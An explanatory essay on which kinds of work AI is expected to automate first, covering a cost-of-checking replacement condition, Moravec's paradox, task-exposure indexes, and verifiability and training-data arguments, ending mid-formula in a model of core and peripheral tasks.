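# Which kinds of work AI is expected to take over first: software, language, administration, science and physical labour

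## What is claimed, and when a machine replaces a worker

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, draft and translate documents, answer customers' questions and solve mathematical problems. In 2025 and 2026 a number of AI researchers and economists argued that one kind of system, trained on general material rather than for a particular trade, could take over most cognitive labour, meaning paid work that produces information, decisions or instructions rather than physical movement. On this view, the same kind of system could do reasoning, language, scientific inference, software design and office administration, though it would take over some of them years before others. Physical work would follow as AI systems came to direct people, control machinery and speed up the design of robots.

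Economists who study this prospect call it transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic effect would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines it roughly, by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and then in more detail, with three alternative tests. AI systems meet the employment test if they can perform, unaided, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or behind more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.

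Neither definition of transformative AI is precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would amount to. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal add that any threshold set as a percentage of human tasks is difficult to apply because the list of human tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did at work in 1800. The same economists distinguish transformative AI, which refers to an outcome, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. AGI could exist for years before that outcome occurred, and some of the disagreement about AI and jobs comes from confusing the two.

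### Advocates and doubters

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim most directly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls AI a "general labor substitute" and predicts that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) places the technology executives Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman in the same camp, along with the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that labour could become optional for the economy if AGI arrives. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and labour's share of national income tends to zero. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a move from specialised prediction machines to systems that may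 be general-purpose in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. They asked contributors to assume such systems and work out the consequences, so the volume is not itself evidence that the systems will come.

In Tawil's classification, some doubters question how soon AI will displace workers, and others question whether it will reduce the total amount of work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect displacement to take several decades, because AI systems are brittle and organisations change slowly. Tawil also places Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, among those who expect a slow pace. The economist David Autor thinks AI could create more work than it removes, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan think it probably will.

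A public statement of July 2026 said only that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" transform the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and two days later Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number near 2,000. Acemoglu signed as well, and the cautious wording doesn't commit signatories to the first camp's view. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal had asked sixteen leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected none, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Several advocates also have a stake in the matter. Amodei runs a company that sells the technology, Korinek is on leave at that company, and Restrepo discloses a seat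 on its Economic Advisory Council. These ties are a reason to judge the argument on its merits rather than by who supports it, though they don't refute it.

### What a general substitute would change

People have lost work to machines before and mostly found other work. Amodei describes the mechanisation of farming in stages. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, and farmers did more of what was left. Combine harvesters and tractors finally did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now a low single-digit percentage do. The people who left went to factories and later to offices, which they could do because farm machines could not do the work there.

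A general-purpose system would eliminate, or at least reduce, displaced workers' options for moving into other jobs. Amodei gives the example of a graduate who might enter finance, consulting or law, which call for similar general abilities. If a machine disrupted only one of these fields, the graduate could still enter the other two, but a machine with those general abilities would disrupt all three together. It might also be able to do whatever new jobs the economy created in response.

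Restrepo's model makes the idea exact. For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing devoted to that work, and α is the amount of computing that reproduces one unit of human work. If no computer can do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the state in which α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, since computers can control machines. A displaced worker then meets the same competitor in every occupation, and in the long run no wage can exceed the price of the computing that would do the same work. People still earn wages in this economy, and on average higher ones than before AGI. Their share of total income shrinks because computing grows and they do not.

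These results rest on the strong assumptions that computing resources grow without limit and that the systems need no human input or guidance. Restrepo also points out that although a finite α means a computer could do the work, it may still be wiser to leave it to a person and use the computing elsewhere.

The weakest point is perhaps the word "every". If a system excels at text but cannot lift a patient, a clerk it displaces could still move to physical work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected robotics to lag behind cognitive tasks. Amodei accepts that physical work may give people some time, though not much, because powerful AI would speed up robot development and then control the robots. He also argues that developers close gaps in general by finding each weakness, collecting tasks that exhibit it and training the next model on them, often within months. His example is image generators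 that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. But drawing hands is a narrow skill with plentiful training examples, so it is rather weak evidence of how fast a gap in manual dexterity would close.

### Four senses of "first"

The claim that AI will affect software before nursing could mean that software is where AI will first be able to do the work, cost less than a person, be used by firms, or change employment. Even within software engineering, these can happen at very different times.

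On capability, Amodei reports that models could barely finish a line of code two years earlier and now write nearly all the code that some engineers ship, including some at Anthropic. Whether the machine is cheaper than the engineer is a separate question, and depends on how long someone must spend reading the code before it is safe to run. Software that moves money between banks needs much more review than a throwaway internal script. Amodei says adoption will take years at some enterprises. He also agrees that AI is probably not displacing jobs yet, although researchers at Stanford report a relative decline in employment among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

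Even an advocate's timetable gives different time ranges for the first and fourth senses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI more capable than everyone may be one to two years away, while the disruption of entry-level white-collar work extends over one to five. The gaps were longer for electricity and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy after their invention because laws, habits and procedures also had to change. The four senses need not be met in the order given here. A firm can buy a system before it pays for itself, and can stop hiring juniors because it expects a capability that no system yet has.

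### Tasks, occupations and the replacement condition

An occupation rarely passes any of these points all at once. Economists treat it as a bundle of tasks. A lawyer, for example, drafts contracts, searches for precedents, calms clients and appears in court. A machine substitutes for the lawyer on a task when it replaces her input, and complements her when it makes her input more valuable, so the same system can do both within one job. Researchers usually take their lists of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which also rates each task for relevance, importance and frequency. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, used those ratings to select "predominantly digital" occupations, with a threshold of 60% of tasks. An occupation can therefore count as digital even if 40% of its tasks, by weight,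 are not.

For a single task the question of replacement becomes a comparison of costs. Let a person do the task for h. Alternatively, let an AI system attempt it for c, and let someone check the result for v. The attempt succeeds with probability p. Assume that the check catches every failure and that a person then redoes the failed task from scratch, again for h. The expected cost of trying the machine first is

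c + v + (1 − p) × h.

This is less than h exactly when

c + v < p × h.

The left side is what the employer spends on each attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and the right side is the human work an attempt saves on average.

The time needed to check an AI's work can determine whether it replaces a person. Suppose a task takes two hours of a person's time at $50 an hour, so h = $100, and an AI attempt costs $4 and succeeds 70% of the time. If the check takes 20 minutes, v is $16.67 and the expected cost is $4 + $16.67 + $30 = $50.67, about half of what the person costs. If the check takes 90 minutes, v is $75 and the expected cost is $109, so the person keeps the task even though the AI is just as capable. The person would keep it even if the AI were free, because the $75 check costs more than the $70 of work that an attempt saves on average.

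When the checker earns the same wage as the worker and the AI attempt costs almost nothing, the wage cancels out, and the condition is met if checking time divided by working time is less than p. With p at 0.7 and a task that takes the worker 120 minutes, 20 minutes of checking (a sixth of the working time) easily meets the condition, but 90 minutes (three-quarters) narrowly fails it.

Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula, with averages from 220 professional tasks. An expert's work cost $361, reviewing the model's draft cost $86, and running the model cost less than a dollar, so the break-even success rate is about 24%. Graders preferred the work of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to the expert's 12.5% of the time, so trying it first raised the expected cost from $361 to about $402. GPT-5, from August 2025, won 39% of the time, which lowered the expected cost to about $307. These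 win rates probably understate p, because they count every tie as a failure, and other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs most often rated them acceptable but inferior. Tawil reports that by March 2026, graders rated GPT-5.4 as good as or better than the expert on 83% of tasks. At that rate and with the old costs, the expected total would be near $150. More than half of that would be the review cost, v, which makes up a larger share of the remaining cost as models improve.

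Letting the machine retry until an attempt passes does not change the condition, provided each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Retrying then costs (c + v)/p on average, which is less than h under the same inequality. Retries lower the cost of the illustrative task with the quick check, which meets the condition, from $50.67 to about $29.50, and raise the cost of the other, which does not, from $109 to about $113.

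Two of the assumptions are more doubtful. The first is that a failed draft is worthless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, allows the repair to take anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the whole task, and finds that GPT-5 could then speed up the GDPval tasks by a factor of 1.12 to 3.56. The speed-up can't go higher because the review alone takes more than a quarter of the time the expert needs for the whole task.

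The second assumption is that someone always checks the work and that the check finds every error. Suppose the employer in the example skips the check. The task then costs $4 plus 0.3 times the damage that an uncaught error does, which is less than the person costs as long as an error does less than $320 of damage. A wrong label on a stock photograph would do less damage than that, but a wrong dose of a drug would do more. So a slow check protects the human worker only where mistakes are expensive. Dropping the check in those cases requires evidence that the error rate is low. Lijo calculates that to show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain a fault, someone must examine 352 drafts and find no faults. An office that processes thousands of similar claims can examine that many, but a firm that commissions one merger agreement a year cannot.

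Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a related conclusion for a whole economy in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, a task counts as automated only if machines do it more cheaply than people at current wages and computing prices. A long tail of tasks stays with people for many years because machines, though capable of doing them, are not efficient enough to be worth the money.

Even where the condition holds, people still have work to do. With the 20-minute check, human time per task falls from 120 minutes to an average of 56, with 20 spent checking and 36 redoing work. Total hours fall unless buyers order a little more than twice as much at the lower price, which optimists expect in many services. Fortune (2026) traces the argument to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who held that efficiency stimulates demand, and applies it to legal services, where lower prices would bring in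 clients who now go without a lawyer. Tawil's counter-example is the supermarket checkout, where one employee overseeing four kiosks replaces four cashiers but shoppers do not buy four times as many groceries.

Arguments about the order of automation mostly concern a single term in the inequality. The old observation that machines easily do some tasks people find hard, and struggle with some people find easy, is about p. For robots it is also about c, because hardware and its upkeep cost money on every attempt. Plentiful training data raises p. Results that a person or a program can check quickly lower v, and they also raise p, since developers can train a system against the test. High pay raises h, which is why developers target expensive professions, but it also raises v if only a member of the same profession can do the checking. Legal responsibility and the need for a human presence mostly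 fall outside the inequality. They affect which tasks an employer can hand over at all, and how far the remaining human work holds back the rest. Because adoption is slow, a machine can be cheaper than a worker before employers put it to use. Whether anyone then loses a job depends on the size of demand.

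## Human difficulty as a guide to the order

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. As Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation. He expected problem-solving to come early, and would have been surprised if computers had not matched the brain at it within a decade. He thought replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" would take much longer.

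Simon expected firms to hand work over according to comparative advantage rather than in that order. Under this principle, work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then use computers for the arithmetic, and the workforce would have fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. In the same way, executives might leave investment decisions to computers and spend their time on employees' grievances. Simon expected people to keep small hand-eye tasks that were not worth automating, along with maintenance, planning for the unexpected, design and personal service.

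Simon's predicted order has proved more accurate than his dates. Computers took about sixty years, not ten, to become good at writing software and solving hard mathematical problems, and robots still lag behind them. Simon also saw that a task's difficulty for a machine is not fixed. An engineer can build a flexible machine or simplify the surroundings until an inflexible one works. Langlois gives the example of railways, where companies laid tracks because a locomotive cannot cross rough country as a walker can. Any ranking of tasks by difficulty therefore assumes that the work will keep its present form.

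### The routine-task hypothesis and its successor

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, credit Simon's essay with many of their ideas, but they sort tasks by a different test. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They expected computers to take over routine office work, such as record-keeping, calculation and the repetitive part of a bank teller's job, and routine manual work, such as sorting and repetitive assembly. They expected computers to make people more valuable at medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuasion, management and testing hypotheses, and to have little effect on cleaning buildings or driving trucks.

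The boundary between the two groups depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down and often cannot state. A driver can cross a busy city without being able to list the rules for doing so, and a programmer in 2003 could not automate a task whose rules nobody could list. Autor and colleagues tested this idea against four decades of American employment. They ranked jobs by their task content in 1960, so the average for each kind of task started at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for routine cognitive work had fallen to the 44th percentile, after a rise in the 1960s, while the average for non-routine work with other people had risen to the 62nd. The changes were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

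The hypothesis fits the period it was built to explain. It predicted later developments much less well, because engineers no longer had to write down the rules. A system that learns from examples can pick up patterns that its makers could not state, and language models now routinely draft legal documents. The economists had allowed for this possibility, noting that pattern-recognition software was in development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

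Ten years later, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne pointed out in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that machines could now do two of the 2003 paper's examples of non-routine work, city driving and reading handwritten cheques. They expected automation to spread to every non-routine task for which large datasets became available. Google, for instance, could test and improve its translation software using United Nations documents that experts had already translated into six languages. Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations and concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk of automation, including many service and transport jobs. That figure does not account for new jobs.

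In their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne name three bottlenecks that would hold automation back: social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation. They also expected robots in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes or offices, because homes and offices are less orderly. Simon made the same point about surroundings.

Frey and Osborne's forecast about translation was right. Driverless cars have reached the roads too, though Waymo, which runs many of them, began testing on public streets more than 15 years ago. Creativity has been less of an obstacle to automation than they expected, at least for text, images and music. Some of their evidence has also held up poorly. They cited IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that doctors at a New York cancer hospital were using for diagnosis and treatment plans. The computer scientist Arvind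 Narayanan now lists Watson among systems that excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in ordinary use.

All these forecasters expected machines to struggle with dexterous work in untidy places, but they disagreed about office and professional work. The 2003 paper predicted that computers would replace clerks first and benefit lawyers, while Simon expected machines to master general problem-solving within a decade.

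### Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary argument

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. People generalised this into Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are easy for machines, and tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for machines. Moravec explained the lag in physical skills by evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement are the result of a billion years of selection, which has made people so good at walking that they find it easy. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are still bad at it.

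Erdil (2024) thinks the idea that older skills are harder for computers captures something important but is incomplete. Communication is an old skill, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil rebuilds the argument from estimates of how much the brain computes and how much information genes can store.

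The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does about as much as one simple arithmetic step in an artificial network, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. That is similar to one H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30.

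Storing the strength of every connection in the brain at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. At two bits per pair it is closer to 750 megabytes, but the brain's connections would still need more than 100,000 times as much space. The genome is therefore too small to specify what an adult brain has learned, though it can specify the brain's general layout, the way it learns and some instincts. On this view, evolution improved the design of the network over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then trains that network within a lifetime.

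Erdil estimates that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as the brain, and far more data. If they also learned as efficiently, they would surpass people at everything. People are still better at some tasks, so the brain must have better algorithms for those. Erdil expects to find these algorithms where a skill is old enough for natural selection to have refined it and where being better at it clearly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing, balancing and grasping meet both conditions. Advanced reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but communicating well brought little benefit when the rest of the species communicated badly, so selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

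Long, strong selection for an ability brings nearly everyone close to the same high standard. People differ much more in abilities that have been under weak selection, and one mathematician may produce ten times as much as another. People judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the rest, so they rate chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. On this view, a wide gap between typical and best performers with equal training time is a sign that machines will take over the task early.

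He expects four kinds of work to go early, in whole or in part:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, although good training data is scarce there;
- software engineering, which is recent, varies a good deal between engineers and has left abundant examples online;
- novels, music and digital art, where the audience does not need the artist to be human;
- much of the remote part of senior management, though people would keep the posts themselves for social and legal reasons.

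Erdil expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work needs dexterity. On this account, working in person is not enough to delay automation. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but Erdil does not think their jobs demand complex perception or movement.

The storage calculation would still hold if it were off by a factor of a thousand. The claim that natural selection found much better algorithms for seeing and moving is weaker, because Erdil infers it partly from machines' poor performance at those tasks, which is what he wants to explain. He concedes that this evidence is not decisive, since evolution might have reached the best possible design early and then stopped improving.

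The rule about variation is the weakest part. One reader of the essay objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are far better than everyone else at physical skills. Another replied that those sports are recent and that older skills vary less. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours and an ordinary person could walk it in about nine, a ratio of only 4.5, but extra time on that scale would not let an ordinary player beat a chess champion. But a task can also show little variation because it is simple. Competent clerks copying figures from a form will mostly produce the same result, and computers took over that kind of work decades ago. A narrow gap between people may mean either that everyone is very good at something hard or that the task is simple, and these cases call for opposite predictions. Erdil offers the gap as one signal among many and says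 it does not always work.

### Turning the theory into scores

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applies the argument to the whole American labour market. He had three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rate more than 19,000 tasks in O*NET, each from 0 to 2, with 2 meaning most open to automation. The ratings cover four criteria:

- performance variance (PV): how much equally trained professionals differ in their results;
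- data abundance (DA): how many digital examples of the task exist;
- tacit knowledge (TK): how little the task depends on experience that is hard to put into words;
- algorithmic gap (AG): how small the brain's natural advantage is, for instance because the task needs no touch or movement.

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks,

E = Σ wᵢ × (PVᵢ + DAᵢ + TKᵢ + AGᵢ)/4 ÷ Σ wᵢ,

where the weight w is 2 for tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation and 1 for the rest. A task that varies widely between people and has abundant data (2 and 2), but needs long experience and some social judgement (0 and 1), scores 1.25.

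Management, technical and scientific occupations score as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The five highest-scoring occupations include online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts, and the five lowest include riggers and power-line repairers. Exposure tends to rise with pay. Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated at higher risk of automation tend to score lower here once other measures are taken into account.

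To validate his ratings, Schaal compares them with an earlier index in which people and GPT-4 judged whether language models could speed up each task. The correlation is 0.72, which is close given how different the instructions were. This shows that language models apply such ratings consistently, but it does not test the ratings against later changes in the labour market. Two of the three models he used as raters, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, also agreed closely (0.81). Google's smaller model rated only about 60% of the tasks and tended to score any job with "technician" in its title as exposed, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians reached the top five. Schaal flags their ranking as a likely error.

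Schaal also notes that his ranking matches Erdil's predictions, but the match is weak evidence because he wrote the theory into the models' instructions. He told the models that high variance suggests a task is easier to systematise, and that physical manipulation calls for a score of 0 on the algorithmic gap. His worked example for that score was repairing plumbing, a trade Erdil already expected to be automated late. Construction could hardly have scored well under those instructions. Schaal acknowledges that the examples may have influenced the models, and he used no human raters of his own.

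The tacit-knowledge scores conflict with those for the theory's other three criteria. They fall as pay rises, because well-paid work needs more experience. A senior manager's decisions may therefore count as highly automatable because of their variance but barely automatable because of the judgement they require. Averaging the criteria equally puts such work somewhere in the middle, but forecasting the order requires deciding which consideration matters more.

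### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan, who expects AI to displace workers over decades, rejects the paradox. He points out that nobody has tested it. A test would involve measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting the results. The paradox's supporters instead cite examples drawn from the problems that AI researchers find interesting.

He divides tasks into four groups. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, and programmers solve thousands of these without attracting attention. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Researchers concentrate on the other two groups. They work on tasks that people do easily and machines do badly, such as playing football, because success is clearly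 possible. They also work on tasks that machines do far better than people, such as searching the web, because these are useful.

If 400 tasks were spread evenly over the four groups, human difficulty would not predict machine difficulty. Without the two groups that researchers ignore, however, all 200 remaining tasks would fit the paradox.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was thinking of 1970s programs that, for example, planned how to stack blocks in a given arrangement. Such programs worked where someone could specify every rule but failed elsewhere, because reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. A machine may not be able to acquire abstract reasoning without the older abilities that underlie it. Narayanan suggests that the limits on machine reasoning are unrelated to biology and may come from a lack of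 real-world knowledge or of ways to check an answer.

Computer vision was once a standard illustration of the paradox. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. Because a supposedly hard skill improved so quickly, Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume that robotics cannot. He thinks the paradox also causes needless alarm, by encouraging people to generalise from chess to running a company. He would rather not rely on such forecasts, because new technology spreads slowly enough for societies to adapt to what already exists.

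### What survives, and how to test it

The paradox fails as a general law because its examples were chosen for being striking. No number of such examples can establish how human and machine difficulty are related across all tasks.

The case against the evolutionary account is less complete. Computer vision refutes the simple version, in which old skills stay hard to automate. Erdil's version allows for it, because he expects early automation where selection was weak or where a machine can learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and photographs are plentiful. But this makes his theory hard to refute, since abundant data can explain why an old skill is automated early and scarce data can explain why a recent one is not. Without independent measures of selection and data, evolution may add nothing to the forecast.

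Language models learned to write code and draft documents mostly from text, without first learning to walk or pick things up, which counts against Narayanan's claim that reasoning depends on older abilities. GPT-5.4 matched or beat experts on most GDPval tasks, though those tasks come with a written brief and are less open-ended than running a company or a research programme.

The narrower claim that skilled movement in cluttered, changing places is hard for machines has held up since Simon wrote, through several complete changes in how engineers build them. That is some reason to expect AI to take over accountancy before plumbing, though not a guarantee, as computer vision shows. It does not help to rank one kind of desk work against another. Bookkeeping and mathematical research are both recent in evolutionary terms, yet computers took over much of bookkeeping decades before they could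 contribute much to mathematical research.

A fair test would start from a list of tasks chosen without regard to AI researchers' interests. O*NET alone would not be enough, because it mostly omits work that machines took over long ago. Researchers could add many such tasks from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which Autor and colleagues used, along with household chores and problems that nobody can solve. For each task they would measure how long people train to become competent and how widely equally trained people differ, using performance records rather than a language model's ratings. They would then record when a machine first matched a typical worker at a set cost. They would also need to adjust for how much money and effort had gone into each problem, because otherwise the results would again reflect AI researchers' interests.

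The most informative tasks would be those for which variation between people and the supply of data give opposite predictions. Recognising everyday objects is an old skill that nearly everyone is very good at, and there are billions of photographs to learn from. Company strategy is a recent skill that executives differ enormously in, and there are few well-documented examples of decisions and their results. The rule about human variation implies that machines would learn strategy first, but they learned to recognise objects first. One pair of tasks is weak evidence, but a few hundred chosen in advance could show whether human difficulty predicts anything that the supply of training data does not.

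## Training data and checkable results

Many AI researchers explain the order of automation by how AI models learn rather than by what people find hard. A language model learns a skill in two main steps, and both suit some kinds of work better than others.

Developers first train the model on recorded human work, mostly text. The model predicts the next fragment of a document, and a training program adjusts the model to make what the author wrote more likely. Professions that write a lot down therefore provide much more practice than those that rely on tacit knowledge.

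The second step is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely. If the task has a definite answer, the grader can be a short program, and developers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes this as the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models that practised on mathematics and coding puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate calculations without being shown how.

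Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. In one common method, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and the program reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in about 85% of groups when the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, but in fewer than 3% when it succeeds once in five. Training on recorded work helps a model succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts.

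### Code, proofs, contracts and management decisions

The conditions for learning vary widely even among kinds of desk work.

| | Recorded examples | Speed of feedback | Cost of feedback | Agreement on what is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A vast public record | Seconds to minutes | Computing time, once someone has written tests | High on whether it runs, lower on whether it does what users need |
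| Formal proof | Far fewer than for code | Seconds to minutes | Computing time, once someone has stated the theorem formally | Almost complete |
| Contract | Many, but often confidential | Hours for a lawyer's review, years for a dispute | A lawyer's time, or a lawsuit | Partial, because the parties want different things |
| Management decision | Few that record both the reasons and the result | Months to years | The money at stake | Low |

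Code and proofs are easy to check because a computer can do most of the checking. Yang (2026) notes in *LLM’s Verification Problem* that anyone can compile and run a program, and that proof assistants can check a formal proof. Checking code is not entirely clear-cut, however, because people choose the tests. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, makes this point and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

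Most contracts never come before a judge, so nobody learns whether a particular clause would have held up. A lawyer can review a draft much sooner, but that costs far more than running a program, and the other side's lawyer may disagree. Management decisions are even harder to learn from. A company that closes a factory never finds out what would have happened if the factory had stayed open, and it cannot repeat the closure in different ways to see which works best.

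### Wei and Karpathy on checking

In 2025 two AI researchers turned these differences into a general forecast. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished grid can be checked quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

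Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that tasks "that are possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- a grader can check a solution within seconds;
- a grader can check many solutions at the same time;
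- the score closely follows the quality of the solution;
- the score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. It can search for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, a problem with all five properties.

Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key does this for a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests does it for a program. If the tests cost $1,000 to write and a model makes 10,000 attempts, they add ten cents to the cost of each attempt. A company that faces a decision only once can't spread the cost of checking it in this way.

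Karpathy argues in *Verifiability*, published four months later, that the best guide to a job's future is now whether a machine can practise the job. In the 1980s it was whether a programmer could specify the job's steps, which is roughly the routine-task hypothesis that economists set out in 2003. Karpathy writes that "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify", while "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify". Practice requires an environment in which the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score. Without practice, progress depends on imitating people or on skills carrying over from other tasks. He therefore expects creative work, strategic work and tasks that combine real-world knowledge and common sense to lag behind mathematics and code.

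Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and most of those benchmarks are easy to check. But he also observes that a hard-to-check benchmark is unlikely to become popular. The sample therefore contains few tasks that could contradict the rule. The same selection problem undermines Moravec's paradox.

The order also depends on what AI companies choose to train on. Dubach's article *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that Karpathy said in a later talk that models do well at whatever the laboratories put into the training data. His example was the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chess was equally easy to check before and after the jump, so checkability alone cannot explain the improvement. Code has a large written record, is easy to check, and is valuable to companies that employ many programmers, so we can't tell from its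 early progress which of these mattered most.

### Data as a by-product of work

If management lacks the written records that already exist for code, the missing data would have to come from somewhere else. Narayanan argues that AI can no longer rely on learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Farboodi and colleagues build a similar feedback loop into their model of the economy.

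In their model, the output of each task is

y = a × l + b × k,

where l is labour, k is capital such as computing, a is what a unit of labour produces, and b is what a unit of capital produces. Either input can do the whole task. With a wage of w and a price of r for a unit of capital, machines are the cheaper choice if r/b is no more than w/a. Rank the tasks from the most to the least productive for capital, and the automation boundary is the last task that passes this test. The boundary can therefore move because prices change, even if machines become no more capable.

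The productivity of capital depends on data:

b = f × D^η.

D is the data useful for the task, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data loses its value. In the economists' illustrations, η is 0.2, so ten times as much data makes capital only 58% more productive. Wei's argument enters the model through the factor f, which differs between tasks and can be higher where results are easy to check, because each unit of work then yields more usable data.

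D grows with everything that people or machines have produced so far. Workers who perform a task therefore create the record from which a machine later learns it, so labour "trains its own replacement", as the economists put it. This requires someone to capture the record. A programmer's work is saved automatically, but a manager may never write down her reasons for rejecting a candidate. Where machines cannot yet do a task at all, AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples. The economists expect this lack of examples to be an early, temporary problem.

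Data from one task can also help with another. Data from writing emails should help an AI write advertising copy, but hardly help it drive. The economists represent these spillovers by making D a weighted sum of the data from all tasks. In their model, if every task receives data from every other, directly or through a chain of other tasks, machines eventually do almost everything. Without spillovers, automation can stop before that point when tasks substitute for one another very easily, because firms put their computing into the tasks that already have plenty of data.

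A core of data-rich tasks, such as software, can then be automated long before the rest of the economy, which the economists call the periphery. The core starts with more data, and its output produces further data that is mostly useful within the core, so machines improve slowly in the periphery. The two also compete for computing power, because a chip cannot do both kinds of work at the same time.

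How much this competition matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one kind of work can stand in for another. Take a case with equal numbers of core and peripheral tasks, equal amounts of labour and capital, and a set to 1. Firms start to automate the periphery when

b(periphery) ≥ b(core)^((σ − 1)/σ).

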